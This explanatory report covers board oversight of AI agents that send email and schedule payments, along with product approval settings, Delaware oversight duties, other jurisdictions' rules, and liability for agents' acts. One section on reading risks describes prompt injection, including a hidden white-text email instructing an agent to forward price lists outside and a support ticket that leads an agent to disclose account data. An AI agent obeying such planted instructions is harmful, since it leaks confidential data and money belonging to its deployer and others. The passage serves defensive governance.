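# How company boards oversee AI agents that use email and other business systems

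## What these agents do in a company and what a board does

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, acting through other systems such as email, databases and payment systems. Companies give agents office work such as sorting a mailbox, answering suppliers, correcting an order or preparing a payment. The organisation that uses an agent is called its deployer, and is usually not the company that built it. The deployer's board of directors may meet only a few times a year, but it has to supervise software that can write to outsiders and move the company's money.

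A hypothetical wholesaler buys kitchen equipment from a few hundred manufacturers and sells it to restaurants and hotels. Its agent works in the purchasing department's shared mailbox and has access to the purchasing and payment-scheduling systems. It takes 2,000 actions in an ordinary week.

### How an agent works

The model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around the model gives it a goal, the material to work on and a list of tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "search the mailbox", "look up an order" or "send an email". When the model's output names a tool, the software runs that tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the job as finished or some limit stops it.

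Suppose a manufacturer emails the wholesaler that the price of a steel pan has gone up by 8% and asks for confirmation by Friday. The agent's goal is to keep open orders consistent with what suppliers report. It reads the email and looks up the order, which still shows the old price. The agent might then search the supplier's contract, in case it fixes the price until the end of the year. Or it might change the price in the purchasing record straight away and send a reply accepting the increase.

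In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) call such a sequence of steps an execution path. The paths they have seen range from a handful of steps to thousands, and they stress that the same agent may follow different paths on different runs of the same task. Even if the agent checks the contract first in a test of the pan email, it may not do so next week.

Conventional automation, by contrast, follows rules that a developer wrote in advance, such as moving any message with "invoice" in the subject line to the accounts folder. It copes badly with messages the developer did not foresee, but it fails the same way every time, and somebody can read the rule to find out why. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), from the Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, explains that developers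 code explicit rules into older software but train AI models on data, and that the models' results are harder to predict and explain.

Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the age of agentic AI*, a white paper for company secretaries, risk managers and directors, goes further and describes agents as having something close to "human-like agency". A board can leave that claim open. Agents are hard to supervise because nobody wrote down the order of their steps beforehand.

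Unlike the agent, a chatbot that drafts text for an employee can't send it. If a buyer at the wholesaler asks a chatbot to draft the reply about the pans, the buyer will read the draft, perhaps correct it, and send it. The draft may be just as wrong as anything the agent writes, but the buyer can catch the mistake before it goes out. Once the software can send messages itself, that check is gone unless the deployer puts it back.

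### Reading, sending and acting

The wholesaler's weekly total breaks down as follows.

| Work in an ordinary week | Actions | Kind | What an error can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier emails read and sorted | 1,500 | Reading | Disclosure of confidential information; an overlooked message |
| Emails sent | 400 | Sending | A commitment that the company did not want |
| Purchasing records changed | 80 | Acting | Wrong goods, prices or bank details |
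| Payments scheduled | 20 | Acting | Money sent to the wrong party or in the wrong amount |

Three-quarters of the actions are reading, which doesn't change the company's orders or move its money but does copy information into the agent's working material, and often onto another company's computers. *Use Google Workspace connectors*, a help page for Anthropic's Claude assistant, says that when Claude retrieves data from a mailbox, Anthropic stores it with the chat on its own servers, so deleting the chat deletes the data.

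A worse disclosure for the wholesaler would be an email that gives one manufacturer's confidential price to that manufacturer's competitor. The agent could do this in two steps, each of which it is allowed to take. Kaptein and colleagues observe that a database read is innocuous, but a database read followed by an external email may be a leak, and nobody can find the leak by inspecting either step alone. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with a firm, Kyvvu, and Kaptein is also affiliated with a university. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but this point doesn't need one, because an agent carries what it has read into what it writes.

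An agent that can send email could commit its company to something the company doesn't want. If the agent accepts the 8% increase that the contract rules out, the manufacturer has the acceptance in writing, and the wholesaler must either pay or dispute whether the message binds it.

Some mistaken actions are obvious, such as a duplicate payment, but an incorrect change to a record can cause harm before anyone notices it. If an agent replaces a manufacturer's bank account number with a wrong one, an employee could pay the next invoice into the wrong account three weeks later, even though the payment process worked as designed. AICD and the Human Technology Institute warn that errors may go undetected for longer when an agent works with high autonomy, and may compound if it runs around the clock. An agent that reads "12" as twelve pans when the supplier meant twelve cases could repeat the mistake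 across many of the week's 80 record changes before the first delivery arrives.

Reading also exposes the agent to prompt injection, which is text in an email, document or web page that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. It works because the model receives the deployer's instructions and a stranger's email together as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An email to the wholesaler might look like an ordinary enquiry to an employee but contain an instruction to the agent, in white text on a white background, to forward last month's price lists to an outside address. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a customer service agent that retrieves a support ticket with planted instructions, follows them and discloses account data.

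Makers of these products acknowledge the problem. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, a help page for its office agent, advises users to pause or cancel a task if the agent opens unexpected sites or asks for unfamiliar approvals, which is sensible for someone who is watching the screen.

The damage any of these errors can do depends on the agent's permissions, which are what a system technically allows the agent to read or change, regardless of its instructions. An instruction never to pay a new supplier makes such a payment less likely, but if the payment system does not let the agent's account add new payees, the agent cannot make the payment through that account.

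### What current products can do without asking

Several widely sold products can now read and send email from a company mailbox. How much they do without a person's approval depends largely on their settings.

Once an employee connects Claude to Gmail, it can search and read mail, write drafts, and send, reply to and forward messages. By default, it asks before sending. In Auto mode, it can send without asking unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check "can miss risky actions". On Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, the customer's account owners decide whether members may skip approval.

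Microsoft's Copilot Cowork drafts and sends email and manages calendars and files. For work accounts, it can also search the organisation's files and post messages in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. Microsoft's list of actions that require approval includes payments, messages to other people and file deletion, but not searching or reading. Users can choose "Don't ask again" to skip the prompt for similar actions in the current conversation, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions*. In preview documentation from April 2026, Microsoft also described an "Approve All" button for approving several waiting actions at once. For a recurring task, Cowork may collect approvals during setup so that the task can later run unattended.

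OpenAI offers what it calls workspace agents inside ChatGPT. They run when an employee asks, on a schedule, or when another program starts them. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, actions that change something in a connected app are set to "Always ask" by default, but for some apps the setting can be changed to "Never ask". OpenAI's separate Outlook app for ChatGPT can reach shared mailboxes, which the wholesaler's purchasing department uses. ChatGPT can read, move and send mail from supported shared mailboxes, within the limits of the customer's Microsoft permissions and workspace settings.

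Scheduled tasks deserve a director's attention because they may run when the person who could step in is unavailable. Google warns users of its agent, Gemini Spark, that they may be unable to stop an unintended action if a schedule runs while they are offline (*Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*). In September, Google (2026) announced an email-reply step for Workspace Studio, its tool for automating office tasks. Administrators can switch the step off, or require the user's approval when a reply may share data outside the organisation.

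With all of these products, someone at the deployer has a say in whether a message can be sent without a person seeing it. A director who hears only that the company uses Copilot or Claude has learned little, and still needs to find out how the company has set the product up and who can change the settings.

### How many companies use agents

Estimates of how many companies use agents vary widely, partly because surveys ask about different things. The Human Technology Institute surveyed 419 directors, senior executives and other decision-makers in Australia in late 2025. Nearly a third of the organisations (32.5%) reported at least one use of agents, and a further 12.9% planned to adopt them. Back-office work, which would include the wholesaler's purchasing, accounted for 31.6% in the breakdown of deployments by business area, slightly behind IT and security (35.6%) and marketing and sales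 (34.5%). AICD and Human Technology Institute also cite a 2026 Deloitte report in which 23% of businesses used agents to at least a moderate extent, a share Deloitte expected to reach 74% within two years.

A white paper from the Governance Institute of Australia cites higher numbers. McKinsey surveyed 200 top executives in Asia, Europe and North America, and more than 80% said their companies were already running pilots. A pilot may involve one team and a test mailbox, so this figure measures interest more than exposure. In another international study, 60% of the Australian respondents said they were already deploying agents. The white paper also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel over 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value and inadequate risk controls.

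The Human Technology Institute's figure is probably the best starting point for a board, since it has a stated sample and counts actual use. But it covers agents of every kind, including those that write software, and none of these surveys isolates agents that can send email or schedule payments. The figure may also be too low, because the leaders who answer a survey may not know about all the AI their company uses. Suppliers don't always say clearly that they have built AI into their products, and employees use tools that nobody has approved.

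### What the board does and what management does

A board oversees an agent by setting limits, getting reliable information and responding to it. Management chooses the product, sets the agent's permissions, monitors its work and fixes what goes wrong. AICD and the Human Technology Institute say the board should agree with management on how much AI risk the company will accept, and they expect the answer to vary by technology and use. For instance, a board might accept an agent that reads internal email but refuse one that writes to customers. Both organisations say directors don't need to be AI experts but do need to understand enough to ask the right questions.

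Few companies hold the board responsible for the daily running of AI. When the Human Technology Institute asked which roles are primarily responsible for the safe, lawful and responsible operation of AI systems, 52.9% of respondents named the chief executive or managing director, 46.1% a technology or data executive, and 21.8% the board. Respondents could choose more than one role. At Commonwealth Bank of Australia, one of the guide's case studies, the board holds the chief executive and the executive team accountable for managing AI risks, and an AI Risk Committee advises on and challenges the higher-risk uses.

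A board cannot check an agent's actions one by one. If the wholesaler's board meets eight times a year, the agent takes about 13,000 actions between meetings, and some 3,250 of them send a message, change a record or schedule a payment. Checking only those, at two minutes each, would take one director 108 hours. The check would also come too late, because the emails would have gone out weeks earlier and the suppliers would have acted on them. Even if directors had the time, approving individual payments would mean doing the purchasing manager's job, which would leave nobody to judge whether the manager does it well.

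The board can instead concern itself with kinds of action and rates of error. If the agent gets one action in a hundred wrong, it makes 20 errors a week. The directors can leave misfiled newsletters to the purchasing department, but if one error puts a false bank account into a supplier's record, they have reason to ask why the agent could change that field at all. The wholesaler's board should decide matters such as whether the agent may pay anybody, how much it may commit the company to, and which errors management must report at once and which can wait for the next meeting. The directors' legal duty of oversight likewise concerns whether they tried in good faith to get such reports and respond to them.

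## What the law asks of directors

The law of the state that chartered a US company governs its directors' duties, wherever the company does business. For roughly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, that state is Delaware, according to Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank. The debate about AI and directors' liability is therefore mostly about Delaware's duty of oversight. Judges developed this duty, which no statute sets out, in lawsuits over payments to doctors, suspicious bank transactions, contaminated ice cream and plane crashes.

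Suppose the kitchen-equipment wholesaler is a Delaware company and its agent sends $300,000 to a fraudster. Shareholders who blame the directors can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. To win, they would have to prove much more than poor supervision.

### How the Delaware duty developed

The duty goes back to *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a 1996 case in the Delaware Court of Chancery. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after US authorities accused it of rewarding doctors for referring patients, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. Judge William Allen approved a settlement under which the directors paid nothing, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system that brings them important information. He also called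 such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. Lawyers still call these suits Caremark claims.

Ten years later, in Stone v. Ritter, the Delaware Supreme Court turned Allen's approach into a two-part test. Directors breach their duty if they "utterly failed to implement any reporting or information system or controls", or if they have such a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for instance by ignoring a serious warning (a "red flag"). The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties because it had not reported suspicious transactions. The directors won because the bank had a reporting system and the plaintiffs could not point to warnings that the board had ignored.

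A board breaches its duty if it has no reporting system or if it ignores the reports it receives. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026), a law firm's guide for boards, joins these two failures with "and", which would clear a board that had no reporting system, because it would have had no reports to ignore.

Plaintiffs rarely got far with these claims before Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), a case about a listeria outbreak that killed three people who had eaten Blue Bell ice cream. Tests had found listeria at some of the company's plants. According to Food Safety News' *The Blue Bell ice cream listeria outbreak and its fallout* (2019), the complaint alleged that the board's minutes contained no evidence that anyone had told the directors about the results or that the board regularly discussed food safety. The directors replied that regulators inspected the plants and that managers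 briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court let the suit go ahead. It reasoned that ice cream was Blue Bell's only product, so its safety was "mission critical" and the board needed its own way of monitoring it.

Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) describes the facts of the case as unusual. They matter for AI because the plaintiffs only had to allege, at that stage, that the board had made no effort to learn about the company's central risk. They didn't have to show that the directors had received a warning and ignored it.

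The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft had killed 346 people. As Meson summarises the ruling, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. The judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed the oversight claim to proceed, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to the company. Boeing also agreed to create a board committee on aerospace safety and to have at least three directors with relevant expertise.

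In January 2023, the court extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run the company. It refused to dismiss a claim that McDonald's former head of human resources had ignored warnings of sexual harassment. A few weeks later, it dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded to the warnings they received. An officer's duty covers the officer's own area, so the wholesaler's finance chief would be accountable for supervising the agent's payments.

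### Why carelessness is not enough

Directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and pay attention, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act honestly in the company's interest. Stone v. Ritter placed the duty of oversight under loyalty rather than care, because a director who knows she must supervise the company and deliberately doesn't is being disloyal to it. The plaintiff must therefore prove bad faith, meaning that the director knew she wasn't doing her duty. Gross negligence isn't enough, even though in Delaware company law the term means something close to recklessness.

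If the wholesaler's directors ask for a quarterly report on the agent, receive a single page and don't notice that it omits changes to suppliers' bank details, they have been careless, perhaps badly so, but not in bad faith. It would be bad faith if they knew nobody reported on the agent's payments and agreed not to ask because the answer might delay a project they liked, even though the company's loss could be the same in both cases.

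The difference between carelessness and bad faith affects whether directors have to pay damages. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for a breach of care, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Many companies have such a clause. A shareholder who wants damages from their directors must therefore allege bad faith, and lawyers who write about AI often stress that the charter won't protect a director against that allegation. The clause does protect directors from damages in every case where they were merely careless, and those cases are likely to be the majority.

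### The second Boeing case

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet, and eight people suffered minor injuries. Boeing workers had removed four bolts to repair rivets and had not put them back or recorded their removal. Shareholders sued the directors again. Zurn (2026) dismissed the suit, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026.

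Before shareholders can bring a derivative suit, they must normally ask the board to sue, unless they can show that the directors couldn't judge the request impartially. The plaintiffs hadn't asked, and they argued that more than half of the directors were too likely to be liable themselves to judge a request impartially. Zurn therefore had to decide whether the alleged facts supported an inference of bad faith, and she didn't rule on whether the directors had supervised the factory well.

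By then, Boeing had the reporting system it had lacked before the crashes. The board discussed safety at every meeting, and its new safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The plaintiffs obtained the board's papers and filled 95 pages of their complaint with extracts about inexperienced workers, faulty parts and debris left in aircraft. They called nearly every report a red flag. Zurn thought that treating the reports this way would turn thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty".

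The judge held that a red flag must put the board on notice that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm, and that the need to act must be so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Many of the reports described ordinary business risks, such as the difficulty of hiring after the pandemic. Others had no proven connection with the missing bolts. The plaintiffs also hadn't shown that the directors knew what the aviation regulator's letters were about.

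The hardest reports to dismiss were about workers who certified steps they hadn't completed correctly. Management told the board in 2023 that the problem had held steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet brought "meaningful improvement". Zurn still found no red flag, because the same reports described training, new tools and an analysis of the causes.

This part of the ruling matters for agents because they will make mistakes for as long as a company uses them. If the wholesaler's board reads every quarter that the agent has entered some wrong prices and that the purchasing department is correcting them and adjusting the agent, a later loss won't make those reports proof of bad faith. The directors would be in a much weaker position if an auditor told them that the agent was unlawfully sending customers' personal data abroad and that management had no plan to stop it.

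Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read it as narrowing directors' potential liability. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, say it reaffirms that bad faith is hard to plead. The second reading seems better because the same judge heard both cases against Boeing, and the main change by the second case was that the board was asking about safety and getting answers.

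### When an agent is central to the business

Under Marchand, boards have the greatest oversight duties for mission-critical risks, but no Delaware court has said when an AI agent counts as one. Meson proposes that it should count if it materially affects a risk at the core of the company's business or legal obligations, and not merely because it could produce a harmful output. His examples are monitoring for money laundering at a bank, moderating content at a social media company, and handling sensitive data on a large scale.

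By that test, the wholesaler's agent probably isn't central. If it stopped tomorrow, the buyers would go back to answering suppliers themselves. A wrong payment would cost the company money, but it wouldn't poison a customer or end the company's right to trade. At a payments company, an agent with the same abilities would be doing the company's main business, moving customers' money, and its errors could breach the company's licence. A hospital group would also find it hard to argue that an agent that reads patients' emails is peripheral.

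An email agent can also affect what a board learns about safety, a possibility that lists of industries don't cover. Suppose a food manufacturer has an agent sort customer complaints, and the agent files reports of illness under general feedback. Sorting mail looks like clerical work, but the board now relies partly on the agent for news of contaminated food. The directors of a company like Blue Bell would have good reason to ask how management checks the sorting.

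The board only has to make a good-faith effort to monitor even a central risk. Zurn wrote, quoting an earlier case, that "Caremark does not demand omniscience". Marchand also leaves directors wide discretion in how they design the monitoring system, so the law doesn't require a special AI committee or a particular report.

### Bad decisions and tolerated illegality

Delaware courts distinguish the risk that a business plan fails from the risk that the company breaks the law. Directors may take business risks, and judges are reluctant to second-guess those decisions, but directors may not knowingly let the company break the law.

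The wholesaler's board might let the agent schedule payments of up to $10,000 without approval because checking them all would cost more than the expected errors. If the errors cost three times as much as expected, the board has made a bad decision, but a Delaware court would almost certainly not hold the directors liable for it. In a 2022 case over the hacking of the software company SolarWinds, which Zurn cites, the judge said that no Delaware court had imposed oversight liability solely for a failure to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case in which one might.

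The SolarWinds case also helps directors when an agent falls for prompt injection. If a stranger's email tricks the agent into paying a false invoice, the company is the victim of a crime. The judge held that how much to spend on preventing crimes by outsiders is a business decision, unless a statute or regulation requires protection. *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026) reports a similar ruling from this year, in which the court said that the duty of oversight concerns compliance inside the company and doesn't extend to detecting misconduct by third parties. A board whose agent handles medical records can rely less on these rulings, because the law requires the company to protect those records.

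But if the purchasing manager told the board that the agent had been paying a manufacturer under US sanctions, and the directors left it running until the end of the busy season, they would be knowingly letting the company break the law for profit. They would be in trouble even if the agent handled only small sums and the purchasing department was unimportant. In 2011, the court considered similar accusations against the leaders of Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive had allegedly flouted mine-safety laws to cut costs. The court refused the shareholders' request to block the company's merger, but said that their oversight claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss. It dismissed the claims in 2017 without ruling on whether the leaders had acted in bad faith, because the merger had ended the shareholders' right to sue on the company's behalf.

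### Are directors personally liable for weak AI oversight?

Articles for directors often warn that AI exposes them to personal liability. Meson calls the decision to deploy or build AI "a Caremark event" and argues that personal exposure begins "before the tool is ever switched on". Akin Gump is more cautious, arguing that directors have no agreed minimum standard to reassure them because AI regulation is patchy, and that even a well-run company may have adopted AI too quickly to have any reporting on it.

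The duty applies from the beginning, but a director is liable only if she breaches it in bad faith and the breach harms the company. The first branch of the test requires an utter failure of oversight, so weak oversight usually doesn't meet it. Meson's opening claim is too broad, because he himself says that bad faith is necessary and that whether AI is mission critical depends on the company.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI. The *duty of oversight* page on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog lists no such decision since, but it is only a selection of posts on the subject. Delaware's Court of Chancery has, however, ruled on AI in a fraud case. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026), its chief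 judge held that a company may be liable if it presents its AI as a working product to attract investment and the AI isn't one.

Still, some Caremark claims survive a motion to dismiss. In January, the court let a claim proceed against the directors and chief executive of eXp, a property brokerage. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) reports that the claim survived because the complaint alleged that they had failed to respond in good faith to clear warnings of sexual misconduct. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal Of Caremark Oversight Claims In Teligent Case* (2026) describes a similar outcome for a claim against the leaders of a drug maker. Neither case involved technology, but the eXp ruling suggests that courts will allow claims about more than product safety, and a failure to respond to warnings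 about an agent could support a claim in the same way.

A claim that survives dismissal may still not lead to a judgment against a director. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) describes the Blue Bell trial, which ended in late March, as the first Caremark trial to finish. It reports that the directors will very probably win, even though their testimony about the company's reporting system "raised the court's eyebrows". The court does not appear to have ruled since. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers went to trial in July 2025, but the parties settled on the second day. A director who settles may pay nothing personally if insurance covers the settlement, as it did at Boeing, but will have spent years in litigation.

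AI could make these suits harder to defend in one respect. Bongiorno and his co-authors point out that a company may be unable to find out why an opaque system acted as it did, which makes it hard to show a court that it has dealt with the problem. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Pierluigi Matera argues, in Meson's summary, that AI does not change the legal standard but does change the evidence by which directors show good faith. If so, minutes showing that directors asked about the agent and followed up on the answers will help them more than technical expertise.

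Directors may face greater legal risk from what the company tells investors. The Boeing shareholders also brought federal securities claims over the company's statements about safety oversight, and those claims survived a motion to dismiss in December 2024. Zurn noted that they concern disclosure about oversight rather than the oversight itself. If the wholesaler states in its annual report that a person approves every payment, but the agent has been scheduling payments alone for months, shareholders could sue over the false statement without proving a Caremark claim.

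### How other jurisdictions differ

Delaware is unusual in requiring bad faith. Elsewhere, a director can breach the law through carelessness alone, and some industry rules give directors specific duties.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Force | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware duty of oversight | Directors and officers of Delaware corporations | Binding; made by judges | A good-faith effort to have a reporting system and respond to warnings |
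| Australia, Corporations Act, section 180 | Directors and officers of Australian companies | Binding; the regulator can sue | The care and diligence of a reasonable person in that position |
| UK Companies Act, section 174 | Directors of UK companies | Binding | Reasonable care, skill and diligence |
| UK Corporate Governance Code, Provision 29 | Companies in the main London listing category | Comply or explain | An annual declaration on whether material controls worked |
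| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act, Article 5 | Management bodies of banks, insurers and other financial firms | Binding directly | Approval and oversight of technology risk management, with ultimate responsibility for it |
| EU NIS2 Directive, Article 20 | Management bodies in energy, transport, health and other listed sectors | Binding through national law | Approval and oversight of cybersecurity measures |

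**Australia.** Section 180 requires directors to use the care that a reasonable person would use in the same office at a company in the same circumstances. A director who never asks what a payment agent can do may breach this duty even when acting in good faith. The section protects honest, informed business judgments, but not a director who never considered the matter, because that director made no judgment. Australian law also forbids a company to exempt its directors from liability to it, so they can't rely on clauses like those in Delaware charters. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) can itself take a director to court and ask for a fine or a ban.

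In ASIC v RI Advice (2022), the Federal Court declared that RI Advice, a company with a financial services licence, had broken its licence obligations by failing to manage cybersecurity risk. Advisers working under the licence had suffered nine cybersecurity incidents in six years. The court ordered the company to pay A$750,000 towards ASIC's costs. Lawyers often cite the case as a warning to directors about technology, although the court made no finding against any director.

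ASIC can also argue that directors breached section 180 by exposing the company to a breach of its own legal duties. It succeeded with that argument against two directors of Storm Financial, a firm that had given unsuitable investment advice. It hasn't yet tested the argument in a case involving an AI agent, but its chair, Joe Longo, told a directors' conference in March 2026 that agentic AI was "an inflection point in how organisations manage risk", according to Tobias in *Why boards need AI agents (before agents need them)*. The speech isn't binding, but directors can take it as a sign of what the regulator may ask about.

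**United Kingdom.** Section 174 holds a director to the standard of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and to a higher standard if the director has special knowledge. If a former software executive on the wholesaler's board sees that the agent can change bank details without a check, a court will expect more of her than of a colleague who spent his career in catering. As in Australia, the company can't excuse its directors from liability for negligence in advance. However, shareholders need the court's permission to pursue a derivative claim. A board that took advice and considered the risk also has a good defence.

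The UK Corporate Governance Code also requires the board to say in the annual report whether the company's material controls were working effectively at the balance sheet date, and to describe any that weren't. This provision applies to financial years that began in or after January 2026, and a company may depart from it if it explains why. The board decides which controls are material. Guidance from the Financial Reporting Council, which publishes the code, suggests they could include controls over fraud and over new technologies such as AI.

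If the wholesaler were listed in London, its board would have to decide whether the check on changes to suppliers' bank details is a material control. If it is, the directors would need evidence that the check also works when the agent makes the change. They wouldn't have to make a declaration about the agent itself. Most companies will publish their first declarations in 2027, so nobody yet knows how much detail boards will give.

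**European Union.** The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires the management body of a bank or insurer to approve and oversee the arrangements for managing technology risk, and makes it ultimately responsible for that risk. Its members must also keep their knowledge of the risk up to date, including through regular training. The act doesn't single out AI agents, but it covers an agent with access to a bank's mailboxes and payment systems.

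The NIS2 Directive gives similar tasks to the management bodies of medium-sized and large companies in the sectors it lists. Member states must make it possible to hold those bodies liable when a company breaches its cybersecurity duties. In serious cases, authorities can seek a temporary ban on the chief executive of a company that the directive classes as essential. Because NIS2 is a directive, the details depend on national legislation, and many member states missed the October 2024 deadline for passing it.

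A wholesaler of kitchen equipment would normally fall outside both EU laws, even if it sold throughout Europe. The laws would cover its bank and many of the hospitals that buy its ovens, so their directors may have to approve security measures for an agent very similar to one that the wholesaler's board can leave to management.

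## Who answers for an agent's actions

When an agent causes a loss, the company that deployed it usually has to pay, and its directors rarely do. The company may recover some of the loss from the software vendor or an insurer. It will also want to know which of its people should have prevented the loss, and several of them may have thought it was someone else's job.

### Why a company can't disown its agent

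In law, an agent is a person or company with authority to act for another, such as a broker who buys shares for a client. An AI agent is not an agent in this sense because it isn't a legal person. It owns nothing, and nobody can sue it for damages.

If one of the wholesaler's buyers orders a sports car in the company's name, the wholesaler can argue that the buyer had no authority to buy cars. The argument may fail if the dealer reasonably believed that he did, but the wholesaler can at least say that another person acted against its wishes, which it cannot say if the AI agent places the order.

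For this reason, the Governance Institute of Australia expects Australian law to treat a company's AI agents as part of its IT systems, so that the company can't distance itself from them as it might from a rogue employee. It concedes that this position is "yet to be fully tested", and that a company may still escape liability for harm that was too remote or that it couldn't have foreseen. It also cites a 2025 review by the Australian Treasury, which found no evidence of a problem in holding companies liable for AI-enabled conduct under consumer law. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for directors from the law firm MinterEllison, likewise states that Australian organisations will generally be liable for what their AI systems do, even without explicit human instruction.

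SEEK, an employment website that contributed a case study to the Governance Institute's white paper, recommends governing an agent as a delegate with limited authority, and Evans and colleagues suggest that boards think of agents as a new category of "worker". Comparing agents to people in these ways helps a board decide what an agent may do, but it is misleading if directors conclude that an agent that exceeds its limits is acting on its own account, as an employee might be.

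### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on the subject is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot answered that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, applied within the 90 days, and spent months asking for a partial refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline didn't pay.

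Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", in which it included its chatbot, and gave no reason. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The description of the chatbot as a separate legal entity was his, though people often attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the website.

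Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which means giving false information without reasonable care. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as a customer, that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. He reasoned that customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

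The ruling has little weight as a precedent. The tribunal's decisions don't bind courts, and Rivers decided this one on written submissions, with an employee representing the airline and Moffatt representing himself. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal academics, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a commentary for lawyers, Sookman (2024) sees it as a small step from earlier law, which already made people liable for their pre-programmed tools.

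The case also leaves open whether a careful company would be liable. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers had no evidence of testing or monitoring to consider. A company that had tested its agent and corrected the errors it found might succeed in a negligence case by arguing that it took reasonable care.

A company may also have to answer for what its agent does on other people's systems. If the wholesaler's agent logs in to a manufacturer's ordering site whose terms forbid automated access, the wholesaler may breach those terms. The Governance Institute of Australia cites a US example, Amazon v. Perplexity, in which a federal court in California ruled in March 2026. That dispute is about Perplexity's own AI browser, which could shop in customers' Amazon accounts, so it is more directly relevant to companies that make agents than to those that deploy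 them.

### Can a company blame the AI?

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bans one version of this defence. The governor approved it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It added *Civil Code section 1714.46*, under which a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

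According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, AI can behave in ways that neither its developer nor its deployer could foresee, and courts may struggle to apply rules that depend on foreseeability and blame. The legislature was responding to this difficulty, but the final law doesn't remove it. Defendants can present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of anyone else involved.

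If the wholesaler's agent emails one manufacturer's confidential prices to a competitor, the manufacturer might sue in California. State law would bar the wholesaler from defending itself by arguing that the agent chose to send the email. The wholesaler could still argue that the leak did no damage because the competitor already knew the prices, or that the vendor had shipped a product with a fault that no customer could have detected. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right, because the manufacturer still has to prove its case and a wholesaler with good evidence keeps most of its defences.

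### When an agent's email makes a contract

A contract claim doesn't depend on carelessness. If the agent's email forms a contract, the wholesaler has to perform it or pay damages, even if it supervised the agent well.

US law has allowed software to form contracts for more than two decades. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *Automated Transactions* section, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a person can also form one, as when the wholesaler's agent writes to a sales manager. Minnesota took the section from the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* reports that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the model statute. The federal E-SIGN Act also applies, including in New York.

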